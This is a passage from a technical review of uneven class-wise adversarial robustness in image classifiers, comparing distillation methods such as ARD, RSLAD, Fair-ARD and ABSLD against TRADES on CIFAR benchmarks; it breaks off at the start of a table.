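*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains the unevenness with a model of two equally common classes. Each input has d features. In class −1, every feature follows a normal distribution with mean −η and standard deviation σ. In class +1, the mean is +η and the standard deviation is Kσ, with K greater than 1. Class +1 is harder to classify because its points are more spread out, so more of them land among the points of class −1.

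The best linear classifier gives all features the same weight, so training only has to choose the intercept b in sign(Σxᵢ + b). On clean inputs, the intercept with the fewest errors is

$$b_{\mathrm{nat}} = g(\eta) = \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta - K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε moves every point of class +1 down by ε and every point of class −1 up by ε. The centres shift from ±η to ±(η − ε), while the spreads stay the same, so the best intercept under attack is g(η − ε). Xu and colleagues show that g increases with η, so g(η − ε) is smaller than g(η). The classifier therefore assigns more inputs to the easy class.

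Take one feature with η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.5. Ordinary training puts the cutoff between the classes at −0.34, and adversarial training moves it to −0.08, closer to the centre of the hard class. The formulas then give these errors:

| | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% |
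| Error under attack, ordinary training | 12.3% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Error under attack, adversarial training | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack by moving the cutoff towards the hard class, which raises that class's error. The move corrects more errors than it causes because, at the old cutoff, the attacked points of the easy class are denser than those of the hard class.

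In real networks, adversarial training usually raises the clean error of every class. Xu and colleagues reproduce this by adding features with a mean smaller than ε. These features help on clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse them, so a robust classifier has to stop using them. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

The model contains no teacher and no small student, so robustness can become uneven without either. Minimizing the average error is enough if one class is more spread out than the other. But the model assumes this difference in spread and doesn't explain why pictures of cats should be harder than pictures of cars.

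A similar effect exists for individual images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear classifier, a perturbation widens the difference in training gradient between images close to the decision boundary and images far from it. For example, if an attack lowers the score for the correct class by 1, the probability of that class drops from 73% to 50% for an image with a score of 1, but only from 99.3% to 98.2% for an image with a score of 5.

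They then compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images of CIFAR-10. As the perturbation budget used in training rose from 0 to 8/255, error grew considerably on the hard images but hardly changed on the easy ones. The network fitted the hard images only late in training, when its robust accuracy on test images began to fall. This experiment sorted images by difficulty, not by class, but a class with many hard images would presumably suffer most.

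### The same weak classes in every network

The next table shows results on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for a PreActResNet-18 that Xu and colleagues trained without a teacher. Robust accuracy is measured against the PGD-20 attack.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 17.3% |
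| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 33.6% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 53.0% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 65.7% |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of which classes will be least robust. After ordinary training, the error rates for deer and horse differ by less than a percentage point, but after adversarial training, horse is twice as robust as deer. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives a geometric explanation. A classifier can separate several classes equally well even when one lies much closer to a decision boundary, and a small perturbation then causes far more errors in that class.

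*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) tested four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with five attacks, two of which did not use the network's gradients. Cat was the weakest class and car the strongest in all 20 combinations of network and attack. Under PGD, accuracy was between 25% and 35% on cat and between 72% and 81% on car. Tian and colleagues also found gaps of up to 40 or 50 points on SVHN and CIFAR-100, up to 80 points on ImageNet and 6 points on MNIST. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) still names cat, along with deer, as the most vulnerable classes for a ResNet-18.

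Under attack, models mostly confuse similar classes. In Tian and colleagues' results, they often classify attacked cats as dogs and attacked dogs as cats, and on SVHN they easily confuse the digits 6 and 8. They rarely confuse an animal with a vehicle. On STL-10, which has similar classes to CIFAR-10, they classified almost no attacked dogs as trucks. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, in which all six animal classes of CIFAR-10 are less robust than all four vehicle classes. Each animal class can be confused with five other animal classes, several of which have the same shape and the same kind of background.

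In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked whether different networks are weak on the same classes. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between different architectures was always above 0.93. It stayed above 0.97 when they changed the optimizer, the learning rate schedule or the weight decay. Most of these figures are for clean accuracy, but five adversarially trained ImageNet networks also had similarities above 0.92 with one another.

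Benz and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the data and not from the architecture or the optimizer. They have good evidence for this about the order of the classes, although the order also depends on the type of disturbance. Under most natural corruptions, such as simulated frost, the weakest class was dog instead of cat. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so two networks can have the same weak classes but very different gaps. The results therefore don't rule out that distillation changes the size of the gap.

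### How much robustness reaches cat and car

Yue and colleagues distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 into ResNet-18 students with ARD, IAD, RSLAD and MTARD. All four students had a higher NSD than the teacher under each of the four attacks tested. Yue and colleagues also calculated what share of the teacher's robust accuracy each student kept on cat, the teacher's weakest class, and on car, its strongest. The table shows these shares under AutoAttack, along with the loss in percentage points.

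| Method | Cat, share kept | Car, share kept | Cat, points lost | Car, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 72.5% | 93.1% | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| IAD | 79.8% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| RSLAD | 89.7% | 94.6% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| MTARD | 63.5% | 96.1% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

The percentage-point figures are calculated from the published shares. The ARD student's accuracy on cat is 16.9%, which is 72.5% of the teacher's, so the teacher's must be 23.3%. Accuracies measured on 1,000 images are multiples of 0.1 percentage points, and 77.2% is the only such teacher accuracy on car that fits all four shares.

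The ARD student loses similar amounts of robustness on the two classes, 6.4 points on cat and 5.3 on car. The loss on cat is much larger as a share of the teacher's robustness because the teacher has so little robustness on cat to begin with. The gap between the two classes is nearly the same in the teacher (53.9 points) and the ARD student (55.0 points). With RSLAD, it shrinks slightly, to 52.1 points.

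Both ways of counting are legitimate. The share shows how much of the teacher's protection survives, and the points show how many more images an attacker can change. But only MTARD clearly widens the gap by both measures, to 59.4 points. MTARD's second teacher is an ordinary network without robustness, and its student has the best clean accuracy of the four, at 87.14%. The clean teacher may therefore be pulling the student away from robustness mainly in the classes where robustness is hardest to learn. (The main results of Yue and colleagues put MTARD's weakest class at 16.1%, while the shares imply 14.8% on cat. The two figures probably come from different runs, so differences of about a point mean little here.)

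These results also depend on which attack is used. Under FGSM, the MTARD student keeps 89.7% of its teacher's accuracy on the cat class, and the RSLAD student keeps 90.3%. Under AutoAttack, MTARD's share is 26 points lower, while RSLAD's is less than 1 point lower. Testing with FGSM alone would not have shown this difference, which is the largest between the methods.

### Whether the student's size explains the loss

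Yue and colleagues next kept the same teacher and varied the student's size. They trained 34-layer WideResNets with width factors from 2 to 10, WideResNets of width 10 with 10 to 34 layers, and ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. Under PGD-20, NSD fell as the students grew, and some of the larger students had a lower NSD than the teacher. Yue and colleagues suggest that small students' robustness varies more between classes because they have less capacity than the teacher and because the loss gives every class equal weight, although some classes are harder to learn.

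Size does seem to matter, but their experiment can't show that it matters because of distillation, since it doesn't include undistilled networks of the same sizes. The class accuracies of Xu and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They trained a PreActResNet-18 and a 28-layer WideResNet separately, with ordinary adversarial training:

| | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy | 17.3% | 65.7% |
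| 28-layer WideResNet, robust accuracy | 22.8% | 70.7% |
| Smaller network as a share of the larger | 76% | 93% |
| ARD student as a share of its teacher | 80.6% | 92.8% |

All the figures are for PGD-20, and the last row comes from Yue and colleagues. Xu and colleagues trained their smaller network without the larger one, yet it has about the same shares of the larger network's robustness as a distilled student has of its teacher's. It is therefore doubtful that the shares measure inheritance. They may only show that a small network is proportionally weaker on hard classes, however it was trained. The comparison uses single networks, and another table in the same paper gives the WideResNet 21.2% on its weakest class, which would raise the share from 76% to 82% without changing the conclusion.

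Size also can't explain the differences between training methods. Yue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and no teacher, and its weakest class had 21.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 91% of the WideResNet teacher's accuracy on cat. The ResNet-18 distilled with ARD had 16.9% on its weakest class, or 72.5% of the teacher's accuracy on cat. The smaller MobileNet-V2 reached 18.6% on its weakest class when distilled with ARD, more than the ResNet-18, although the ResNet-18 did better with the other three methods.

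The second explanation, equal treatment of classes, has a similar problem, because TRADES also gives every class the same weight. So did the losses for the largest students, whose NSD was close to the teacher's. Equal weights therefore don't by themselves make a student less even than its teacher. Yue and colleagues do show that unequal weights help. Fair-ARD, their reweighted version of ARD, raises the ResNet-18's robust accuracy on its weakest class to 29.2%, compared with the teacher's 23.3%. A ResNet-18 therefore has enough capacity to be more robust on its weakest class than ordinary ARD makes it, and its low accuracy on cat is partly a result of how the loss divides that capacity between classes.

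NSD also exaggerates the effect of student size. If a student scored 4 points lower in every class than a teacher averaging 53%, the gaps between classes would stay the same, but NSD would rise by about 8%. Larger students' averages drop less, so their NSD is lower even if the spread in points is the same.

The soft labels may be part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues tested this with adversarial training on hand-made labels. They first gave the correct class a probability of 0.8 for every image, then changed it to 0.95 for images from hard classes and 0.65 for images from easy classes. In a ResNet-18, the change raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 30.2% for one of the two weakest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the other, while the average stayed at about 52%.

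A robust teacher probably does the reverse, because it is likely to be less confident about cats than about cars. Its student would then get the softest labels for the classes that most need sharp ones. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that soft labels can shift robustness between classes, but because it used no teacher, it doesn't show how much those labels contribute to a distilled student's weakness.

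### Distilled students compared with TRADES

TRADES is the natural baseline for these students because their CIFAR-10 teacher was also trained with it. Each cell in the next table gives average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The columns marked 2023 are from Yue and colleagues, and those marked 2025 are from Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | ResNet-18, 2023 | ResNet-18, 2025 | MobileNet-V2, 2023 | MobileNet-V2, 2025 |
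|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.13 / 17.4 | 46.44 / 16.8 | 46.10 / 12.4 | 44.38 / 18.5 |
| TRADES | 49.01 / 21.2 | 48.17 / 25.9 | 47.39 / 20.5 | 46.25 / 22.1 |
| ARD | 49.05 / 16.9 | – | 48.20 / 18.6 | – |
| IAD | 48.95 / 18.6 | – | 48.02 / 17.4 | – |
| MTARD | 46.10 / 16.1 | – | 39.42 / 9.8 | – |
| RSLAD | 51.18 / 20.9 | 51.25 / 25.5 | 49.93 / 19.6 | 50.67 / 23.9 |
| AdaAD | – | 50.91 / 24.7 | – | 48.81 / 22.5 |

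Of the 12 distilled students in the table, nine are more robust on average than the TRADES network of the same architecture, but only two have a more robust weakest class. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, nine have a more robust weakest class. Researchers who compare distillation only with ordinary adversarial training could therefore conclude that it protects weak classes, even though TRADES usually protects them at least as well without a teacher.

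Average robustness can hide a large difference on the weakest class. The ARD and TRADES versions of ResNet-18 differ by only 0.04 points on average, but the ARD student's weakest class is 4.3 points less robust. The 4.3-point difference is probably real, because the figures are means over five runs and Yue and colleagues left out the standard deviations for being too small. On MobileNet-V2, ARD has the better average but is 1.9 points less robust than TRADES on the weakest class.

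Most of ARD's deficit on ResNet-18 exists before any attack. On clean images, its accuracy on the weakest class is 61.0%, against 64.8% for TRADES. If cat is the weakest class in each case, which is very likely, 3.8 of the 4.3 points come from cats that the student misclassifies without any perturbation. The remaining half point comes from cats that it misclassifies only when attacked. Average clean accuracy again does not show this, because ARD's is a point higher than that of TRADES.

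One possible reason is that the student copies its teacher's mistakes, which are presumably most common on cats. But a student trained with RSLAD copies them too, and its clean accuracy on the weakest class is only 2.1 points below that of TRADES. It makes up for this because the attack causes it to misclassify fewer of the images it had classified correctly.

Yue and colleagues find RSLAD's ResNet-18 student 0.3 points behind TRADES on the weakest class, and Zhao and colleagues find it 0.4 points behind. Both differences are too small to matter. However, both methods score more than 4 points higher on the weakest class in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 results than in Yue and colleagues'. Their checkpoint rule probably explains much of the increase, although it didn't raise the figure for ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-18.

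Results for MobileNet-V2 are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues find RSLAD 1.8 points ahead of TRADES on the weakest class and 4.4 points ahead on average, while Yue and colleagues find RSLAD 0.9 points behind on the weakest class. The four comparisons between RSLAD and TRADES range from −0.9 to +1.8 points on the weakest class and from +2.2 to +4.4 points on average. The average gain is reliable, but any effect on the weakest class is too small to detect with these data. Part of the average gain may come from RSLAD's longer training.

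Distillation looks better when measured by NSD. In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, RSLAD (0.304) and AdaAD (0.322) both have a lower, and so better, NSD than TRADES (0.350), although their worst class is slightly weaker. RSLAD's average is 3.1 points higher than that of TRADES, and none of this gain comes from the weakest class, so the other nine classes improve by about 3.5 points on average. RSLAD is therefore the better choice for making robustness more even overall, but an attacker who can choose which class to attack would find the two networks equally easy to fool.

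The choice of attack can also change the apparent ranking of methods. Under PGD, TRADES leads RSLAD on the ResNet-18's weakest class by 2.0 points in Yue and colleagues' results and by 1.9 in Zhao and colleagues' results. The lead almost disappears under AutoAttack, so in this case PGD, the weaker attack, makes distillation look worse for weak classes than it is.

### A hundred classes

On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues used a larger teacher, a WideResNet-70-16, and reported accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes instead of the single weakest class. The table gives average accuracy, accuracy on the weakest tenth and NSD, all under AutoAttack.

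| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 21.78 / 2.3 / 0.747 | 24.36 / 2.4 / 0.764 |
| TRADES | 23.55 / 3.2 / 0.756 | 24.39 / 3.2 / 0.739 |
| RSLAD | 26.46 / 3.7 / 0.703 | 26.32 / 3.3 / 0.724 |
| AdaAD | 26.60 / 4.2 / 0.721 | 23.80 / 1.6 / 0.807 |

RSLAD raises the average by 2 to 3 points over TRADES, and NSD improves for both students. On the weakest tenth of classes, RSLAD gains 0.5 points with ResNet-18 and 0.1 with MobileNet-V2. These classes have 1,000 test images in total, so the gains amount to five images and one image. Both gains are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.6 points at this level of accuracy.

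The choice of attack matters here too, but in the opposite direction from CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the ResNet-18 student distilled with RSLAD has 7.4% accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 5.6% for the TRADES network, but most of this advantage disappears under AutoAttack.

Which distillation method is better for ResNet-18 also depends on the measure. AdaAD has the higher average and is more robust on the weakest tenth, while RSLAD has the lower NSD. All three differences are too small to support a firm choice. For MobileNet-V2, AdaAD is worse than TRADES by every measure, and its accuracy on the weakest tenth is half as high.

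In each of the eight networks, whether trained with or without a teacher, the attack succeeds on at least 95% of the test images from the ten weakest classes. On clean images, the ResNet-18 student distilled with RSLAD correctly classifies 29.4% of the images in its weakest tenth of classes, so the attack turns most of these correct answers into errors. A user who saw only the student's average robust accuracy of 26.46% would not know that some classes have almost no protection.

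## Training methods that strengthen the weakest class

Most distillation losses treat every class alike. To make a model more robust on a weak class such as cats, a trainer can give the cat images more weight in the loss, attack them with larger perturbations during training, or give them sharper labels. Fair-ARD changes the weights, and anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) changes the labels. Several methods that don't use a teacher change the weights, the perturbations or both.

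On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, ABSLD raises a small student's robustness on its weakest class by about 6 points but lowers its average robustness by 1 to 2 points. On CIFAR-100, every method leaves the weakest classes with almost no robustness.

### Fair-ARD: counting the steps to the decision boundary

Yue and colleagues give more weight to classes whose images lie close to the decision boundary. The exact distance is hard to compute in a deep network, so they run PGD on each image and record the step t at which the student S first gives a wrong answer:

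$$d(x,y) = \min\{\,t \in \{0,\dots,K\} : S(x^{(t)}) \neq y\,\}$$

An image that the student misclassifies before any attack scores 0. If the attack has ten steps, an image that changes class at the sixth scores 6, and one that survives them all scores 10. The average over all images of class k is κ_k, and the weight of the class is

$$\omega_k = \kappa_k^{-\beta}$$

Fair-ARD then rescales the weights so that their mean is 1. Suppose attacks need 4 steps on average for cats and 8 for cars. At β = 2, the raw weights are 1/16 = 0.0625 and 1/64 ≈ 0.0156, with a mean of 0.0391. Dividing by the mean gives 1.6 for cat and 0.4 for car, so a cat image counts four times as much as a car image. The exponent β controls how far the weights spread:

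| β | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.22 |

The weight multiplies the whole ARD loss for an image, and β = 0 gives plain ARD. Each epoch uses loss weights computed from the previous epoch's student, because the averages require the entire training set and a batch of 128 images contains only about 13 per class.

An older method, FRL, measures difficulty by whether the attack succeeds. Counting steps is more precise when the attack succeeds, because it distinguishes an image that changes class at the first step from one that changes at the tenth. But the count is 10 both for an image that changes class at the tenth step and for one that never changes, whereas FRL distinguishes these two cases.

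Yue and colleagues tried values of β up to 3 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The weakest class did best at β = 2 and worse at 3, perhaps because very unequal weights make training unstable. They then used β = 2 for all other students, datasets and distillation methods. The table gives average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Base method | ResNet-18, equal weights | ResNet-18, class weights | MobileNet-V2, equal weights | MobileNet-V2, class weights |
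|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.05 / 16.9 | 49.13 / 29.2 | 48.20 / 18.6 | 48.03 / 24.0 |
| IAD | 48.95 / 18.6 | 49.28 / 25.6 | 48.02 / 17.4 | 47.72 / 27.1 |
| RSLAD | 51.18 / 20.9 | 51.23 / 25.1 | 49.93 / 19.6 | 50.22 / 26.3 |
| MTARD | 46.10 / 16.1 | 50.60 / 22.6 | 39.42 / 9.8 | 49.66 / 22.8 |

The weakest class improves by 4 to 13 points in all eight cases. Except for MTARD, the average changes by no more than 0.33 points.

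For the ResNet-18 trained with ARD, the weakest class gains 12.3 points under attack while the average stays steady, so the other nine classes must lose about 1.3 points each on average. Clean accuracy on the weakest class also rises, from 61.0% to 68.1%. If the same class is weakest in both measurements, 7.1 of the 12.3 points come from cats that the student previously failed to recognize even without an attack.

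With class weights, MTARD's average robustness rises by 4.5 and 10.2 points for the two students, but its clean accuracy falls by more than 5 points for both. Yue and colleagues explain that the weights shift influence from MTARD's clean teacher to its robust one. That shift would raise robustness even if it were the same for every class, so the MTARD results are poor evidence that weighting classes differently helps.

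Yue and colleagues also combined ARD with each of three existing fairness methods and trained a ResNet-18 with each combination. CFA gave 49.73% average and 20.0% worst-class accuracy, FRL gave 47.84% and 23.9%, and FAT, which penalizes the variance of the risk between classes, gave 48.22% and 25.9%. The 5.3-point lead on the weakest class that they report in their abstract is over FRL, and the lead over FAT is 3.3 points.

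They regard the result against FRL as rough evidence that counting steps measures difficulty better. But the two methods also use different formulas to turn difficulty into weights, so the result could be due to the measure, the formula or both. Fair-ARD also had an advantage because they had tuned its β on the same network and dataset.

### ABSLD: a separate temperature for each class

In *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed changing the labels instead of the weights. They published the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and extended it in a 2025 paper, the source of many comparisons in earlier sections.

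ABSLD keeps the loss of RSLAD, which uses the teacher's soft labels on clean and perturbed images alike. The student's temperature stays at 1, but the teacher has a separate temperature for each class. After every epoch, the trainer updates the temperature τ_k of class k:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|}$$

R_k is the student's risk on class k, measured as its cross-entropy against the correct label on perturbed images, and R̄ is the mean over all classes. All temperatures start at 1, and η is 0.1. If the risks are 1.8 for cat, 1.2 for horse and 0.6 for car, the mean is 1.2 and the new temperatures are 0.9 for cat, 1.0 for horse and 1.1 for car.

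Because of the denominator, the value for the class furthest from the mean changes by exactly 0.1 each epoch, however small the remaining differences are. Over the 300 epochs of training, a hard class could therefore reach the lower limit of 0.5 after five epochs, and an easy class could reach the upper limit of 5 after forty.

Suppose that the teacher gives an image of a cat these probabilities at temperature 1. Other temperatures change them as follows:

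| Teacher's temperature | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a student's logit is the student's probability minus the target. If a student gives cat a probability of 0.4, the gradient therefore has a magnitude of 0.2 with the original label, where the target is 0.60, and 0.38 with the label at temperature 0.5, where the target is 0.78. Early in training, a lower temperature has much the same effect as a higher weight. The effects differ later because a higher weight leaves the target at 0.60.

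Sharpening can make a teacher's mistake worse. If the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog, with 0.6 on dog and 0.3 on cat, a temperature of 0.5 raises dog to 0.78 and lowers cat to 0.20. Weighting makes the student learn the mistake faster but leaves the target probabilities unchanged.

Clean and perturbed images have separate sets of temperatures, because a class may be hard in one form but not the other. The training attack also uses the adjusted labels. Zhao and colleagues report that training each student takes about a day on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090). The adjustment should add little time, since the risks are calculated from outputs that training already computes.

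### The experiments behind the temperatures

ABSLD builds on the test described earlier, in which sharper hand-made labels for hard classes made the weakest classes more robust. The experimenters decided in advance which classes were hard.

In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues ran a more informative version under AutoAttack, with temperatures that adapt during training. Label smoothing here means giving the correct class a fixed probability below 1 and spreading the rest evenly. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

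| Labels | Average | Worst class | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, no teacher | 47.16 | 18.0 | 0.368 |
| Label smoothing with class temperatures | 46.09 | 25.7 | 0.295 |
| Teacher's labels (RSLAD) | 51.25 | 25.5 | 0.304 |
| Teacher's labels with class temperatures (ABSLD) | 50.25 | 31.0 | 0.256 |

Class temperatures add 7.7 points to the weakest class without a teacher and 5.5 with one, and lower the average by about 1 point in both cases. Their effect therefore doesn't depend on distillation. The teacher's labels separately add about 4 points to the average and 5 to 8 to the weakest class.

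Zhao and colleagues also trained a student with the temperatures fixed by hand at the two limits, 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones. It reached only 45.34% on average and 24.4% on its weakest class, far below ABSLD. Its NSD was slightly better, at 0.251 compared with ABSLD's 0.256, so choosing by NSD alone would mean choosing the student that is worse on both other measures.

One likely reason for the failure is that a temperature of 5 leaves almost no information in the labels of the easy classes. The adaptive rule limits this effect. A student that copies a label of 0.39 for every car has a cross-entropy of 0.94 on cars even if it never misclassifies one. The measured risk for cars then rises towards the mean or above it, and the rule stops raising their temperature. Because the rule measures risk by cross-entropy, ABSLD evens out the student's confidence more directly than its accuracy.

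### How far the two-class theorem reaches

Zhao and colleagues support the method with a theorem about one hard and one easy class. A network trained on equally sharp labels for the two classes has a higher risk on the hard class. By the theorem, the difference in risk shrinks if the hard class gets a sharper label and the easy class a softer one, provided that both labels stay above 0.5 and the hard class still has the higher risk.

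The proof starts from a network that gives every image a probability of 0.5 and treats training as a single gradient step. The gradient for each class is the product of how strongly the parameters affect the logits for images of that class, which the trainer can't change, and the distance between the label and 0.5. If both classes have a label of 0.8, this distance is 0.3. Raising the hard class's label to 0.95 increases its distance to 0.45, and lowering the easy class's label to 0.65 reduces its distance to 0.15, so the gradient grows by half for the hard class and shrinks by half for the easy one.

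Real training takes many thousands of steps, and after the first step the network's outputs no longer equal 0.5. A two-class problem also has only one other class that can lose robustness when the hard class gains it. On CIFAR-10, a change that makes the network more robust on cats may make it less robust on dogs, which are also a hard class.

The theorem concerns cross-entropy against the hard label, not accuracy or attacks. The soft labels used in training directly affect this loss. A student that exactly reproduced soft labels of 0.8 for both classes would have a risk of 0.22 on each. With labels of 0.95 and 0.65, the risks would be 0.05 and 0.43, although the student classifies every image correctly in both cases. The theorem excludes this extreme case because it reverses the order of the classes, but a milder version of the same effect occurs whenever the student partly fits its labels.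 The difference in risk can also shrink because the easy class gets worse, without the hard class improving.

A second theorem applies the argument to temperatures and adds the assumption that the teacher ranks the correct class first, which Zhao and colleagues consider true in most cases. Their teachers classify 84.91% of the clean test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 60.96% on CIFAR-100. The rates on training images, which matter here, are probably higher, but the mistakes are likely to fall mostly in the hard classes, where ABSLD lowers the temperature. The theorems make it plausible that sharper labels help the hard class, but experiments are needed to measure how much they help and what drawbacks they have.

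### Methods without a teacher

Four methods for plain adversarial training serve as the usual comparisons:

- FRL, from Xu, Liu and colleagues, adjusts both the loss weight and the training perturbation of each class according to the network's accuracy on it.
- CFA, from Wei, Wang and colleagues, sets up the training attack separately for each class. It also averages the network's weights over training, with a check on how robust the weakest classes are.
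- WAT, from Li and Liu, updates the class weights with a no-regret rule. Over many rounds, such a rule does almost as well at finding the classes with the highest loss as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight.
- DAFA, from Lee, Lee and colleagues, sets weights and perturbations so that robustness moves between similar classes.

In a newer method of 2025, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* applies distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the least favourable mixture of data within permitted limits. For classes, this takes the form

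$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w \in W}\ \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$$

where L_k is the adversarial loss on class k and W is the set of permitted weights. If W allowed every possible weighting, the maximum would put all the weight on the worst class and training would ignore the rest, so the limits on W decide the trade-off. The paper derives an exact formula for the best weights, which avoids a search at every update. The 2025 comparison by Zhao and colleagues doesn't include this method.

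Shah and colleagues list further work on class differences by Amerehi and Healy (2025), Mou and colleagues (2025) and Zhu and colleagues (2026). Li and colleagues generate more images of the weakly robust classes for student models trained without the original training data.

Wang and colleagues' *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) concerns accuracy on clean images. "Robust" in its title doesn't refer to adversarial attacks, so its worst-class figures are not comparable with the ones here.

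### Costs and gains under AutoAttack

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods with the same two student networks. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, then accuracy on the weakest class for CIFAR-10 and on the weakest tenth of classes for CIFAR-100. The Fair-ARD row shows results for class weights combined with ARD on CIFAR-10 and with RSLAD on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 |
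|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.17 / 25.9 | 46.25 / 22.1 | 23.55 / 3.2 | 24.39 / 3.2 |
| FRL | 46.54 / 28.1 | 43.53 / 28.4 | 21.10 / 2.8 | 23.28 / 2.7 |
| CFA | 50.37 / 26.7 | 50.68 / 23.9 (doubtful) | 25.83 / 4.9 | 23.78 / 3.2 |
| WAT | 45.97 / 29.5 | 42.73 / 27.3 | 17.52 / 3.8 | 17.96 / 3.5 |
| DAFA | 48.05 / 29.0 | 45.41 / 28.0 | 25.20 / 4.0 | 21.78 / 2.3 |
| RSLAD | 51.25 / 25.5 | 50.67 / 23.9 | 26.46 / 3.7 | 26.32 / 3.3 |
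| Fair-ARD | 47.97 / 25.1 | 46.62 / 27.6 | 26.15 / 3.9 | 25.79 / 4.0 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 / 31.0 | 48.71 / 30.3 | 25.39 / 5.6 | 24.57 / 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ABSLD correctly classifies 55 more images of its weakest class under attack than one trained with RSLAD, but 155 fewer images of the other nine classes, an average loss of 1.7 percentage points per class. For MobileNet-V2, the gain is 64 images and the loss is 260. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the attacker. An attacker who can choose which class to attack will choose the weakest, so the gain in that class then matters more than the loss in the others.

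TRADES had about the same worst-class accuracy as ordinary distillation, and ABSLD did better than TRADES on both measures in all four settings. Distillation adds enough average robustness that ABSLD can give up some of it to strengthen the weakest class and still beat TRADES. This is the best evidence so far that distillation can help the weakest classes, although only with a loss designed to do so.

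Among the methods without a teacher, DAFA has the best trade-off between robustness on the weakest class and average robustness for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It gains 3.1 points over TRADES on the weakest class and loses 0.1 on average. WAT gains slightly more on the weakest class but loses 2.2 points on average, and 6 on CIFAR-100. In the 2024 paper, ABSLD led the best competitor by 2.9 points on the weakest class. That lead fell to 1.5 points in 2025, when Zhao and colleagues added WAT and DAFA to the comparison.

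ABSLD's gains on CIFAR-100 are real but small. Under attack, the ResNet-18 student correctly classifies 19 more of the 1,000 test images in the weakest ten classes, a gain of about twice its standard error. The MobileNet-V2 student correctly classifies 34 more, which is more than three times its standard error. In the other ninety classes, the two students correctly classify 126 and 209 fewer images, respectively. Both still misclassify at least 93% of attacked images from the weakest ten classes.

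PGD understates how much average robustness is lost by protecting weak classes. ABSLD's average is higher than RSLAD's in three of the four settings under PGD, but lower in all four under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the average for ABSLD's students is about 7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a drop of 4 to 5 points for RSLAD's students.

On Tiny-ImageNet, ABSLD raises accuracy under AutoAttack on the weakest tenth of classes from 0.9% to 2.3%, but lowers average accuracy from 18.78% to 17.70%. The temperatures in this experiment could only range from 0.9 to 1.1, so the labels hardly changed. ABSLD also helps the weakest class under some ordinary image noise. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, a ResNet-18 trained with ABSLD has 54.7% accuracy on its weakest class, compared with 49.3% for RSLAD.

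Temperatures can also be combined with the older techniques. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding class weights to ABSLD gave 49.96% on average and 31.8% on the weakest class. Adding larger training perturbations for hard classes, up to twice the normal budget, gave 49.17% and 35.0%. The full combination is 9.5 points above RSLAD on the weakest class, the largest such gain in the 2025 paper for this student, but 2.1 points below it on average.

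### Disagreements between and within the papers

Fair-ARD's ResNet-18 has 29.2% accuracy on its weakest class in the paper that introduced it and 25.1% in the paper on its competitor, ABSLD. Zhao and colleagues also reran the versions built on other losses, which helps to locate the problem. The figures are again average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | Yue and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
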